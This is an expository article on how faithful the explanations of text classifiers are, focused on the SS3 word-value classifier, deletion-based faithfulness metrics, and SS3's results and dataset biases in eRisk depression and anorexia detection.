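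*Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examines prototype networks. A language model first turns the text into a list of numbers, its encoding. The network measures how similar the encoding is to each learned prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight for each category, and adds up the results. It explains its prediction by showing training examples that represent the most influential prototypes.

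The study found two faults. First, some of these networks rank the prototypes by similarity alone and ignore the weights. A prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 would then rank above one with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1, although the first contributes 0.09 to the score and the second contributes 0.6. Second, a prototype has no text of its own, so the network shows the user the training example with the closest encoding, even though that example played no part in the calculation. In the two designs that Koulogeorge and colleagues measured, every prototype differed from the example representing it.

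To correct this, they rank prototypes by weight times similarity, allow only positive weights, and replace each prototype with the encoding of its nearest training example. Average performance rose by 0.7 and 0.6 points in two designs and fell by 2.9 in the third. They describe the losses as minor, though one model in the third design dropped from 66.7 to 53.0 on one task.

Even the corrected ranking uses only contributions to the winning category. If A, B and C were prototypes instead of words, the ranking would still put A first, although removing A would not change the label.

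SS3 shares this last weakness but not the others. It sets every word's value during training, before it processes the text it classifies. "Therapist" has the same value in every post, so its presence cannot encode anything SS3 has worked out from the rest of the text. The coloured words are also the ones SS3 used, and their values come from word counts. Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that a prototype network still depends on a language model to encode the text. Even its corrected explanation therefore leaves that step unexplained.

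When SS3 scores a text by adding the confidence values of single words, the remaining gaps between its explanations and its decisions come from the display and the decision policy. A developer can fix many of them without retraining the model, for example by colouring words according to how their values differ between categories and recording which rule triggered a flag.

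## What do faithfulness tests measure, and what have they found?

Most automatic tests of faithfulness delete the words that an explanation marks as important and record how the prediction changes. If those words drove the prediction, the model should become less confident in its label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores that many later studies have adopted:

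comprehensiveness = probability of the label for the full text − its probability without the selected words

sufficiency = probability of the label for the full text − its probability for the selected words alone

The label is always the one the model chose for the full text. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.40 without the three highlighted words, and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. Both are good results for the explanation, because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, despite its name, should be low.

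SS3 gives every word a value instead of selecting a few, so a tester has to decide how many words to delete. For such explanations, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words in turn and average the results. They also score random rankings to show how an uninformative explanation would score.

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. These are the results for a neural network that classifies film reviews:

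| Source of the ranking | Agreement with people's marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Attention gave the most plausible explanations, meaning the ones that agreed best with people. LIME's explanations were more faithful as measured by word deletion, because deleting the words LIME ranked highest changed the prediction more than deleting the words attention ranked highest.

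DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate these scores for select-then-predict models, which they considered faithful by construction as long as the selector and the predictor are independent. This exemption was too broad, because one of the designs they used trains the two networks together, and Holvoet later showed that networks trained this way can encode the label in the selection.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six measures by how reliably they rate relatively faithful explanations above random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and took less computing time. However, this is a modest test, because a measure can pass it without being able to tell two reasonable explanations apart. For future work, the study proposes the stricter test of trying the measures on a model such as linear regression, where researchers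 already know the faithful explanation.

### Testing the three-word document

The document with words A, B and C allows a small version of that check. SS3 scores the document 1.0 for technology and 0.7 for business. The test needs a probability, and these scores are not probabilities. The simplest substitute is technology's share of the total score, 1.0 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.59.

| Deleted word | Technology | Business | Technology's share | Comprehensiveness |
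|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.59 | |
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | +0.09 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | −0.05 |

When a display colours words by their technology values, A is the darkest word, so a tester would delete it first. Deleting A raises technology's share, so the explanation gets a negative score. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative score counter-intuitive if the deleted words were really the reason for the prediction.

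The test score is negative because A also supports business. Deleting A removes 60 per cent of the technology score but 71 per cent of the business score, and the test measures technology's lead over business. If the display coloured words by technology minus business, the tester would delete B first and the test score would be +0.09. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the negative score reflects a flaw in the highlighting.

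But the result also depends on the substitute for a probability. Softmax is another common choice, and a tester could apply it to all four categories or only to the two leading ones:

| Substitute for a probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | −0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Softmax over four categories | +0.09 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Softmax over technology and business | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.02 |

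With softmax over four categories, A becomes the most important word. Travel and food score zero but still receive part of the probability, and deleting A brings technology's score closer to theirs. A tester could therefore make either display look better by choosing how to convert scores into probabilities.

For SS3, it is safer to measure the margin in the classifier's own units or to check whether the label changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) records only whether the label changes after deleting the top words, and averages over different numbers of deleted words. This measure is coarser but needs no probabilities.

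### Low scores for good explanations

An explanation can also score badly because the text contains more evidence than the classifier needs. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, of which an annotator marked only one. The marked words alone were enough to reproduce the prediction, but deleting them changed the probability by only 0.001 because the other attack was still there.

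Deleting the ten most darkly shaded words from a 10,000-word Reddit history may hardly change the result, even if every shade is correct, because hundreds of other words support the same category.

Carton and colleagues ran both tests on six datasets with logistic regression, random forests and two kinds of neural network. This is one of the few studies to test a linear text classifier, but it deleted or kept the words that people had marked, not those with the largest weights in the model. Comprehensiveness was very low for logistic regression and random forests, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, a neural language model and the most accurate of the four. In five of the six datasets, the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the two simpler models. The same words can get very different scores from different models. The results don't show whether the simpler models' own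 explanations were faithful.

Their version of comprehensiveness also replaces negative values with zero. In the three-word document, this would give A the same score as a word that SS3 ignores, so the test's most informative result would be lost.

### Comparing different models

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, examined the practice of applying one explanation method to two models and calling the higher-scoring model more interpretable. They used eight classifiers, a BERT and a RoBERTa model for each of four datasets. BERT and RoBERTa are closely related language models. A post-hoc method called integrated gradients ranked the words in each text. Crothers and colleagues then replaced the words with a marker for an unknown word, starting with the most important, until the label changed. They calculated this score:

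fidelity = 100 × (1 − average share of the text masked when the label changes)

If the label never changes, the whole text counts as masked and the score for that text is zero.

| Dataset | F1, BERT and RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT and RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 and 92.0 | 49.1 and 45.5 | 35% and 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 and 90.7 | 30.4 and 11.8 | 9% and 86% |
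| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 and 83.0 | 10.3 and 5.0 | 88% and 94% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 and 74.6 | 67.8 and 72.2 | 5.5% and 14% |

BERT and RoBERTa classify the Wikipedia comments almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity score is more than twice as high. About 91 per cent of these comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A good classifier should still label the shortened comment harmless, but doing so lowers its fidelity score. RoBERTa's low score may reflect robustness more than a poor explanation.

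Masked texts also look unlike anything in the training data. One classifier rated the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1 per cent positive. Masking the three most important words lowered this to 71.7 per cent, but masking more words raised it to 94.8 per cent, even though almost no text was left. Crothers and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of masked and complete texts and found that the two grew further apart as more words were masked. For film reviews, which averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words), masking two words was enough to move a text far from the training examples.

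The score can even change greatly within one type of model. Crothers and colleagues retrained their models on texts that four attack programs had altered to cause errors. BERT's fidelity score on ordinary Civil Comments texts rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack, but it hardly changed on film reviews. They conclude that such scores are useful for comparing explanations of one model, but not for ranking models by interpretability.

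### Word-count models have the same problem

Unfamiliar input is hardly a problem for an additive word-count model, but comparing scores between such models is still unsound.

The naive Bayes classifier for film reviews shows why. It labelled "predictable with no fun" negative with a margin of 0.62, of which 0.41 was the starting score. Deleting "predictable" lowers the margin to 0.09, and deleting "no" as well lowers it to −0.44, which changes the label. Changing the label therefore takes two of the four words, for a fidelity of 50. If the developer set the starting score to zero, the margin would be 0.21 and deleting "predictable" alone would change the label, for a fidelity of 75. Each word contributes the same amount in both versions, and a table of contributions explains both perfectly.

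Comprehensiveness also depends on the scale of the model's scores. Suppose a logistic regression model gives a text log-odds of 0.3, and deleting one word lowers them to zero. The probability falls from 0.57 to 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.07. Doubling the intercept and every coefficient would leave all the model's labels unchanged but raise the word's comprehensiveness to 0.15.

Carton and colleagues try to make models comparable by dividing comprehensiveness by the difference between the probability for the full text and the probability for an empty one. This accounts for a model's preference for one label, but it assumes that deleting some words should not lower the probability much more than deleting all of them. That assumption fails for the film review, where the probability of "negative" is 0.65 for the full text, 0.60 for an empty text and 0.52 without "predictable", because "fun"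 remains and is evidence against "negative". Dividing 0.13 by 0.05 gives 2.6, which their method would cut to 1. The correction has another problem for SS3, because an empty text has a total of zero, which leaves the winner's share undefined.

A fidelity score can therefore help a developer choose between two ways of colouring the same SS3 predictions, but it cannot show whether SS3 is more interpretable than BERT or another word-count model.

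### Tests with a known answer and tests on real texts

In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) check their post-hoc method, FRED, on linear models before relying on it for complex ones. FRED makes many copies of a text, and each word in a copy has a 50% chance of being replaced. To measure a word's importance, it subtracts the average prediction for the copies without the word from the average for all copies.

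If FRED replaced words with a meaningless marker to explain an SS3 category score, it would rank the words exactly as SS3 does. A word worth 0.6 is present in half the copies, so it adds 0.3 to the overall average and nothing to the average for the copies without it. Its importance is the difference, 0.3, which is half its value, and the same holds for every word.

Lopardo and colleagues' other option replaces a word with one of the same type but opposite sentiment, such as "great" with "awful". They use an opposite because replacing "great" with "amazing" would probably change very little. The copies then read more like normal text, but the result depends on the values of both "great" and "awful". A developer checking SS3's colours this way could therefore find a disagreement even if the colours were right.

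*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) compares real texts instead of using altered ones. It defines consistency as the probability that another text with the same explanation has the same label. It also defines sufficiency, differently from ERASER, as the probability that another text to which the explanation applies has the same label.

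An explanation that consists of highlighted words applies to every text containing those words. Suppose SS3 flags a user and the display highlights only "therapist". If 100 users wrote that word and SS3 flagged 30 of them, the explanation's sufficiency is 0.3. The word may have contributed exactly what the display shows, but a psychologist who concluded that writing "therapist" leads to a flag would be wrong about 70 of those 100 users.

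A full list of contributions does better on consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its values add up to the model's output, apart from a constant. The same reasoning applies to SS3 when the decision policy only compares totals, since two texts with identical contributions have identical totals and therefore get the same label. This guarantee no longer holds if the explanation shows only the ten darkest words.

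Both measures depend on the texts being classified. On a forum for psychotherapists, many more unflagged users would write "therapist", so the sufficiency of that explanation would fall even if the classifier stayed the same. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore advise that faithfulness may need rechecking in each new setting.

### Deleting keywords from hate speech

Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, tested explanations on 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive. Two of their classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, used TF-IDF word values. Both combine many decision trees, so the effect of one word can depend on which others are present, unlike in SS3. Carvalho and colleagues deleted the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the F1 score fell from 0.79:

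| Words deleted | Fall in F1, random forest | Fall in F1, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with SHAP | 39 points | 37 points |
| Chosen with LIME | 28 points | 28 points |
| Marked by people | 25 points | 27 points |
| Random | 19 points | 18 points |

The table shows the largest fall for each method, but the methods did not always delete the same number of words. The fairest comparison is between LIME and random deletion for the random forest, because both removed up to seven words per comment. LIME caused a fall of 28 points and random deletion 19, so LIME's rankings contained information about the model.

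SHAP's result for the random forest is harder to interpret. Its best setting limited the total weight of the deleted words, not their number. On average, SHAP deleted about 12 words per comment and random deletion about 4, while the comments averaged only 12 to 15 words. Carvalho and colleagues also counted comments with too few words left as not offensive, so part of the 39-point fall probably comes from deleting almost everything. For XGBoost, both methods deleted about 4 words on average, which makes SHAP's advantage there more convincing.

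Deletion tests that treat a fall in F1 as evidence of a good explanation can count a good explanation as a bad one, because F1 compares predictions with the correct labels. If a classifier wrongly calls a comment offensive because of one word, a faithful explanation will identify that word, and deleting it corrects the prediction and raises F1. Comparing each prediction with the model's original prediction would avoid this problem.

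Carvalho and colleagues also asked two language models, LLaMa3 and Gemma3, to classify the comments and name the words behind each decision. Deleting those words lowered F1 by 20 to 23 points, and the researchers concluded that the language models' explanations were less faithful than those from SHAP and LIME. But this compares drops in F1 across different classifiers, which Crothers and colleagues warn against. Carvalho and colleagues report no random deletions for the language models, so it is unclear how much F1 would have dropped if random words had been deleted instead.

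### Linear classifiers as a yardstick

Since the weights of a linear model are easy to inspect, some researchers use them to judge the explanations of other models. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to classify more than 100,000 texts and explain each label. Patil also trained logistic regression and another linear classifier on the same tasks. For each text, Patil multiplied the words' TF-IDF values by their coefficients and took the five strongest words or word pairs for the label and the five strongest against it. The study then measured what share of them DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in its explanation. These are the shares with logistic regression as the yardstick:

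| Task | Words for the label, when DeepSeek-R1 was right / wrong | Words against the label, when DeepSeek-R1 was right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Types of entity, such as album or company | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.12 / 0.21 |
| News topics | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.15 / 0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.28 / 0.21 | 0.13 / 0.20 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, it mentioned more words that supported the label and fewer that contradicted it. Patil points out that this measures agreement with an outside classifier, not faithfulness to how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer.

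The pattern may also appear when DeepSeek-R1 faithfully explains its mistakes. According to the description of the experiments, "the label" is the one the linear classifier predicted. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 classifies a story about a footballer's contract as business, while the linear classifier correctly predicts sports. "Contract" and "million" then count as words against the label. DeepSeek-R1 would naturally mention them to justify its answer, and they may well be the words that misled it.

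Patil also deleted words from the news stories and had DeepSeek-R1 classify them again. The model's accuracy was 85.4 per cent after random deletions, 84.8 per cent without the supporting words and 87.7 per cent without the contradicting ones. Deleting the supporting words lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points compared with random deletion, and the drop should have been far larger if those words had been essential to DeepSeek-R1. The weights of a linear model faithfully describe that model, but they are a weak guide to what a language model depends on.

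### Explanations of legal judgments

In October 2026, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* tested whether making a classifier fairer affects its explanations. The classifier, LegalBERT, predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. The paper compared an ordinary version with one trained using an added penalty, which was intended to reduce stereotypes and pushed the model's internal representations of opposite words further apart. Each version was trained five times with different random starting points.

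It did not make the predictions fairer. The average F1 score was 0.670 without the penalty and 0.656 with it, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. The sufficiency of SHAP explanations did get worse, as these averages for 200 test judgments show (lower is better):

| Share of the text kept | Ordinary version | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
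| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalised version did worse in all five runs, and it also did worse when tested with integrated gradients. Pairing the words at random instead of with their opposites had almost the same effect, so the cause was the type of penalty, not the stereotypes it targeted. Comprehensiveness hardly changed.

It is less certain whether the explanations became less faithful. The study compares two different models on texts with at least 90 per cent of the words masked, and it acknowledges that probabilities for such texts may be unreliable. The results add to the doubt, because keeping ten times as many of the most important words should bring the prediction closer to the original, but the ordinary version barely improved and the penalised version got worse. The penalty may simply have changed how LegalBERT responds to heavily masked text.

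### The missing test of SS3

Nobody appears to have tested SS3's explanations for faithfulness. Burdisso and colleagues write that confidence vectors make it "fairly straightforward" to justify a classification, and support this with the coloured posts of subject 9579. Their PySS3 paper also describes SS3 as able to "visually explain its rationale". These are illustrations, and a well-chosen example cannot show how often the darkest words decide the label.

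The score is a sum of word values, so checking that deleting a word lowers the score by that word's value would only test the software. A more useful experiment would measure how well the display identifies the words that put the winning category ahead. It should use one trained model throughout and a task with many categories, such as the eight topics in PySS3's tutorial. With only two categories, the printed equations give each word a value of almost zero in its weaker category, so ranking the supporting words by value would produce the same order as ranking them by the difference between their values in the two categories.

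For each new text, the tester would rank the words in three ways: by their value for the winning category, as the ordinary display does, by the difference from the closest rival, and at random. The tester would then delete the same number of words from each ranking and record the margin and the label after every deletion. Against a fixed rival, the ranking by difference must lower the margin fastest, so the test would measure how much more slowly the margin falls with the ordinary display. In the three-word document, deleting B alone produces a tie, while a tester who follows the ordinary colours has to delete both A and B before technology loses its lead. If the gap is small on real texts, the ordinary display is good enough. The tester should report results separately for correct and wrong labels, because the explanation matters most to users when the classifier is wrong.

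For depression detection, the tester would delete whole posts. For each user SS3 flagged, the tester would remove the darkest posts from before the flag in one run, and random posts from before the flag with the same total number of words in another. The word counts must match because long posts tend to look darker. After each run, the tester would record whether SS3 still flags the user, after which post, and whether the comparison of totals or the four-times rule triggered the flag.

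## How well does SS3 predict, and does its evidence reflect the condition or the dataset?

Researchers have tested SS3's predictions far more thoroughly than its explanations, mostly on data from eRisk. The first test used the campaign's 2017 depression task, which contains the Reddit histories of 887 users:

| | Depressed, training | Others, training | Depressed, test | Others, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
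| Users | 83 | 403 | 52 | 349 |
| Posts | 30,851 | 264,172 | 18,706 | 217,665 |
| Posts per user | 372 | 656 | 360 | 624 |
| Words per post | 27.6 | 21.3 | 26.9 | 22.5 |

David Losada and Fabio Crestani, who built the dataset, found the depressed users by searching Reddit for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". They read the matches and kept only people who clearly mentioned a diagnosis, so "I have depression" was not enough. Burdisso and colleagues warn that both groups may therefore contain people with the wrong label.

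One qualifying statement was "In 2013, I was diagnosed with depression". Some of these users may have written their posts years after the diagnosis, so "early" detection at eRisk, which means detection after few posts, may come late in the illness.

### What ERDE rewards

Under ERDE, the penalty is 1 for missing a depressed user or flagging one long after the deadline of 5 or 50 posts. The penalty for a false alarm is only 0.13, the share of depressed users in the test data (52 ÷ 401), so nearly eight false alarms add as much to the score as one missed user. This may be reasonable for a screening tool, but ERDE scores need a baseline. A program that never flagged anyone would miss all 52 depressed users and score 12.97 per cent.

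| System | ERDE5 | ERDE50 |
|---|---|---|
| SS3, simplest policy | 12.60% | 8.12% |
| SS3 with the growth-rate rule | 12.70% | 7.72% |
| Best of the 30 submissions in 2017 | 12.70% | 9.68% |
| Never flagging anyone | 12.97% | 12.97% |

SS3 had the best score on both measures, though its ERDE5 was hardly better than that of flagging no one. The 30 submissions came from eight research groups, and for seven of those groups, even the best ERDE5 was worse than that of flagging no one. ERDE5 scores were poor largely because each history was delivered in ten chunks. A depressed test user's first chunk contained 36 posts on average, so the five-post deadline had usually passed before a system could make its first decision. SS3's precision and recall imply that it correctly flagged 33 people under the simplest policy. About 26 of those flags must have been too late to count for ERDE5, compared with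 about 8 for ERDE50.

The ERDE50 result is more impressive, with two qualifications. SS3 did not take part in the 2017 campaign, and Burdisso and his co-authors made the comparison afterwards, when the other scores were public. They also added the growth-rate rule to avoid errors like the one on subject 1914, who was in the test data, so the 7.72 per cent is not an independent result. The 8.12 per cent is more trustworthy because they chose its settings by cross-validation on the training data.

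SS3's F1 score was 0.52 with the simplest policy and 0.54 with the extra rule. Six of the 30 submissions scored above 0.54, and the average was 0.39.

### SS3 and logistic regression

Burdisso and colleagues also compared SS3 with standard classifiers that processed each user's whole history as one document:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS3 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
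| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.39 |

SS3 found about 31 of the 52 depressed users and raised 18 false alarms, while logistic regression found about 33 and raised 26. With only 52 depressed users, a recall of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the experiment cannot show which classifier is more accurate.

When the classifiers received one post at a time, SS3's F1 score (0.54) was again about the same as those of logistic regression (0.53) and the support vector machine (0.55). Naive Bayes had the best ERDE5, 10.6 per cent against 11.0 for SS3, but it achieved this by flagging about 370 of the 401 users, which would make it unusable.

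### Later editions of eRisk

In the 2018 depression task, 79 of the 820 test users were depressed, so a system that never flagged anyone would have had an ERDE (error score) of 9.63 per cent. Bucur and Dinu (2020), in *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text*, list the two leading entries. A team that included Burdisso had the lowest ERDE5, 8.78 per cent, but an F1 of only 0.38. Another team had the lowest ERDE50, 6.44 per cent, with an F1 of 0.64. Burdisso's team used a forerunner of SS3 in two of its entries that year.

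The organisers replaced the chunks with single posts in 2019, which made ERDE5 more meaningful. In *UNSL at eRisk 2019*, Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019) describe how they entered SS3 in all three tasks with the settings from the 2017 experiment. One task was to detect anorexia in 73 of 815 users. These are their two best entries and one from a competing team, CLaC:

| Entry | Precision | Recall | F1 | ERDE5 | ERDE50 |
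|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS3, best ERDE5 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 5.53% | 3.92% |
| SS3, best ERDE50 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 6.14% | 2.96% |
| CLaC | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 5.73% | 3.12% |

SS3 had the lowest ERDE5 and ERDE50 of all 50 entries. But CLaC came within 0.2 points of both scores and raised far fewer false alarms, about 38 compared with about 150 for the second SS3 entry. SS3's main advantage was speed. It processed up to 2,000 posts per user for five entries in 23 hours, while CLaC took more than 11 days to process 109 posts per user.

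SS3 flagged users after only two or three posts on average. Burdisso and colleagues call this policy "too hasty" and point out that the scores were better than the decisions. When they ranked users by the anorexia total minus the other total, eight of the top ten after one post belonged to the anorexia group. After 100 posts, all ten did in one entry's ranking. The word values therefore contained information that a policy that waited for more posts could have used.

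SS3 did worse when the task was to measure how depressed a person was. The team had to convert SS3's totals into answers to a 21-question depression questionnaire, and for most entries it filled in some answers at random. One entry put 40 per cent of users in the correct severity level out of four. When the team ran the same method 1,000 times, the average was 30 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

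SS3 remained in use after that, including in the system that came second among 38 entries in the 2025 task on gambling risk in Spanish. But eRisk has moved towards tasks that suit SS3 less. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in the ninth edition that supplied whole conversation threads instead of isolated posts. The tenth edition, described in *eRisk 2026* (2026), combines symptom ranking with contextual and conversational detection. In the conversational task, according to CLEF's *eRisk* page, participants talk to language models that simulate people, trained on different user histories, and decide whether each one shows signs of depression. SS3 could not conduct these conversations, although it could score the replies.

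### Transformers and large language models

Recent eRisk teams mostly use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. No published study appears to compare SS3 with a current large language model on the same users. SS3 would probably do worse, since a language model can distinguish "I don't think I'm depressed" from a plain statement of depression and can connect posts written weeks apart.

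High scores from other datasets are weak evidence of how large the gap is. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* reports an F1 of 0.918 for MentalBERT, a transformer adapted to mental health, on 19,800 posts and comments from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. MentalBERT's task was to classify single posts, many of which presumably mention depression openly, whereas SS3 scored 0.54 at classifying people, most of whose posts are about other things.

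Language models can also explain their answers, but their explanations raise the problem that SS3 was meant to avoid. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked three fairly small models to estimate anxiety and depression from transcripts of 111 people talking about their lives during lockdown, and to cite the keywords behind each estimate. The models' scores correlated at up to 0.87, but their keywords hardly overlapped. For depression, any two models shared only 7 to 17 per cent of the keywords they cited between them. Two models can reach the same score from different evidence, but with so little overlap, the reasons a clinician received would depend on which model the clinic had bought.

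In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) compared explanations from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro with passages that mental health professionals had marked in 1,017 posts. The explanations included 45 to 62 per cent of the marked passages. This measures agreement with experts, which is plausibility, although Bolegave and Bhattacharya call it faithfulness. Current models are much better, so the percentages are probably out of date.

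SS3's word values really do produce its score, but they may be values for the wrong words.

### What SS3 learned about depression

Burdisso and colleagues published the hundred words with the highest global values for depression in the 2017 training data. Most fall into a few groups:

| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mental health and its treatment | "depression", "suicidal", "psychiatrist", "Prozac", "Zoloft", "OCD" |
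| Other medical conditions | "PCOS" (polycystic ovary syndrome), "EDS" (Ehlers-Danlos syndrome) |
| Skin and appearance | "acne", "makeup", "Stridex", "Neutrogena", "NYX", "AHA", "BHA" |
| The video game Dota | "MMR", "Wards", "Rune", "Viper" |

They regard the specific words as a strength. "Prozac" is much rarer than "depression", but its global value is similar, which makes sense because "I'm taking Prozac" is as informative as "I'm taking antidepressants". Information gain, a common way of selecting words, missed many of these terms. But SS3 also gives high values to the names of an acne treatment and a Dota character.

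They also explain one abbreviation on the list, "KP", as Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company, which would fit a group of people under medical care. But the list also includes "AHA" and "BHA", which are acids used in skincare. In discussions of skincare, "KP" usually means keratosis pilaris, a harmless condition that causes rough skin and that people treat with those acids. This second reading seems more likely. If so, "KP" refers to a skin condition and isn't evidence that the writers were under medical care.

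### How a dataset produces such words

With only 83 depressed users, some of these words could easily be there by chance. Suppose 200 different hobbies each attract one in 100 Reddit users, whether or not they are depressed. In a random group of 83 people, about ten of those hobbies would have three or more followers, at least 3.6 times the normal rate. A classifier trained on this group would treat the vocabulary of those hobbies as evidence of depression. SS3 makes this more likely because it counts occurrences instead of people, so one person who writes a lot about a game can supply most of its vocabulary.

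The Dota words may have got onto the list this way. Bucur and Dinu analysed the topics in the 2018 depression data, whose training set included the 2017 users. They found words such as "game" and "Fallout" (a video game series) among the topics of users who were not depressed, while depressed users wrote more about their feelings and events in their lives. It is therefore doubtful that gaming in general indicates depression in this data, though Dota in particular still might.

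Other words may reflect a real difference between the groups that has little to do with depression. "PCOS", "makeup" and "NYX", a cosmetics brand, would also help distinguish women from men. If the depressed group contained a larger share of women than the comparison group, SS3 would have learned to give women higher depression totals. A larger training sample chosen in the same way would not correct this, because it would contain the same imbalance.

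The search for statements of diagnosis finds people who have seen a doctor and are willing to write about it, so words like "Prozac" and "psychiatrist" are excellent evidence of belonging to this group. They are much less useful for finding people who are depressed but have never sought help, whom early detection is mainly meant to reach. A clinician who saw "Prozac" in dark green would probably consider it the most reliable word in the display, although what it reliably indicates is treatment.

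SS3's results on self-harm in 2019 raise the same question. The organisers supplied no training data, so Burdisso and colleagues assembled several training sets of their own:

| Training data for the positive category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts about self-harm | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Users with anorexia or depression | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Reddit posts and tweets about self-harm | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

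The second model was not trained on any posts collected for self-harm, but it found 85 per cent of the at-risk users. The team interprets this as a sign that SS3 works well when the subject changes. It could equally mean that SS3 had learned to recognise people who discuss their mental health on Reddit, whatever the condition, which would fit the model's low precision.

The third model's positive examples included tweets, while its negative examples came only from Reddit, so it would have counted any word more typical of Twitter as evidence of self-harm. The three models differed in other ways, including their negative examples, so the table cannot prove that the tweets caused the false alarms.

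### Four kinds of error

Burdisso and colleagues examined users whom SS3 had misclassified in the 2017 test and describe four common cases:

- SS3 flagged users from the comparison group who, when the researchers read their posts, often did seem to be depressed.
- SS3 missed users labelled as depressed who wrote about subjects such as sports and music and gave little or no sign of depression.
- The depression total came close to the other total but never overtook it.
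- The growth-rate rule flagged a user because of a very small change.

They attribute the first two to the labels and the last two to the classifier. If they are right about the first, SS3's true precision is higher than 0.44. They cite a World Health Organization figure that 4.4 per cent of the world's population has depression. At that rate, roughly 15 of the 349 comparison users would be depressed. If SS3 had flagged all 15, its precision under the simplest policy would rise from 0.44 to 0.64. Depression may be more common among Reddit users than in the general population, but mistaken labels are unlikely to account for most of the 42 false alarms.

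The researchers were not clinicians, however, and they knew that SS3 had flagged these users when they read the posts. Someone who looks for signs of depression in several hundred personal posts will often find some. The researchers also don't report how many errors of each kind they found. In a fairer check, clinicians would read a mixture of flagged and unflagged histories from the comparison group, without seeing SS3's colours or decisions.

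The second kind of error can occur even when the label is correct, because a person with depression may write only about football. No classifier that relies on text alone could identify that person, so improving SS3's word values would not help.

### Testing on other data

A classifier that has learned the quirks of a dataset should do worse on data that someone else collected. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained depression classifiers on some social media platforms, tested them on others, and found that performance fell substantially. They also identified confounding factors that can make researchers overestimate how well such classifiers work.

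The problem remains even when all the data comes from one platform. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, point out that three Reddit depression datasets, including eRisk's, cover different forums and periods and define depressed users differently. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) trained models on one of three Reddit datasets and tested them on the others. BERT, which could use any pattern in the text, often did worse than models restricted to the symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire. The restricted models could not learn about topics such as Dota or skincare because the questionnaire has no questions about them.

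Transformers therefore still have the same weakness as word counters. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* also found that performance dropped consistently when its models classified posts from an unfamiliar platform.

### The interviewer's questions

The clearest case of a bad cue, which Burdisso helped uncover, comes from clinical interviews. The DAIC-WOZ dataset contains 189 interviews in which Ellie, an animated character controlled by a person in another room, asks people about their lives and mental health. In several studies, researchers had reported better results when their models also used Ellie's side of the conversation, and argued that her questions provide context for the answers.

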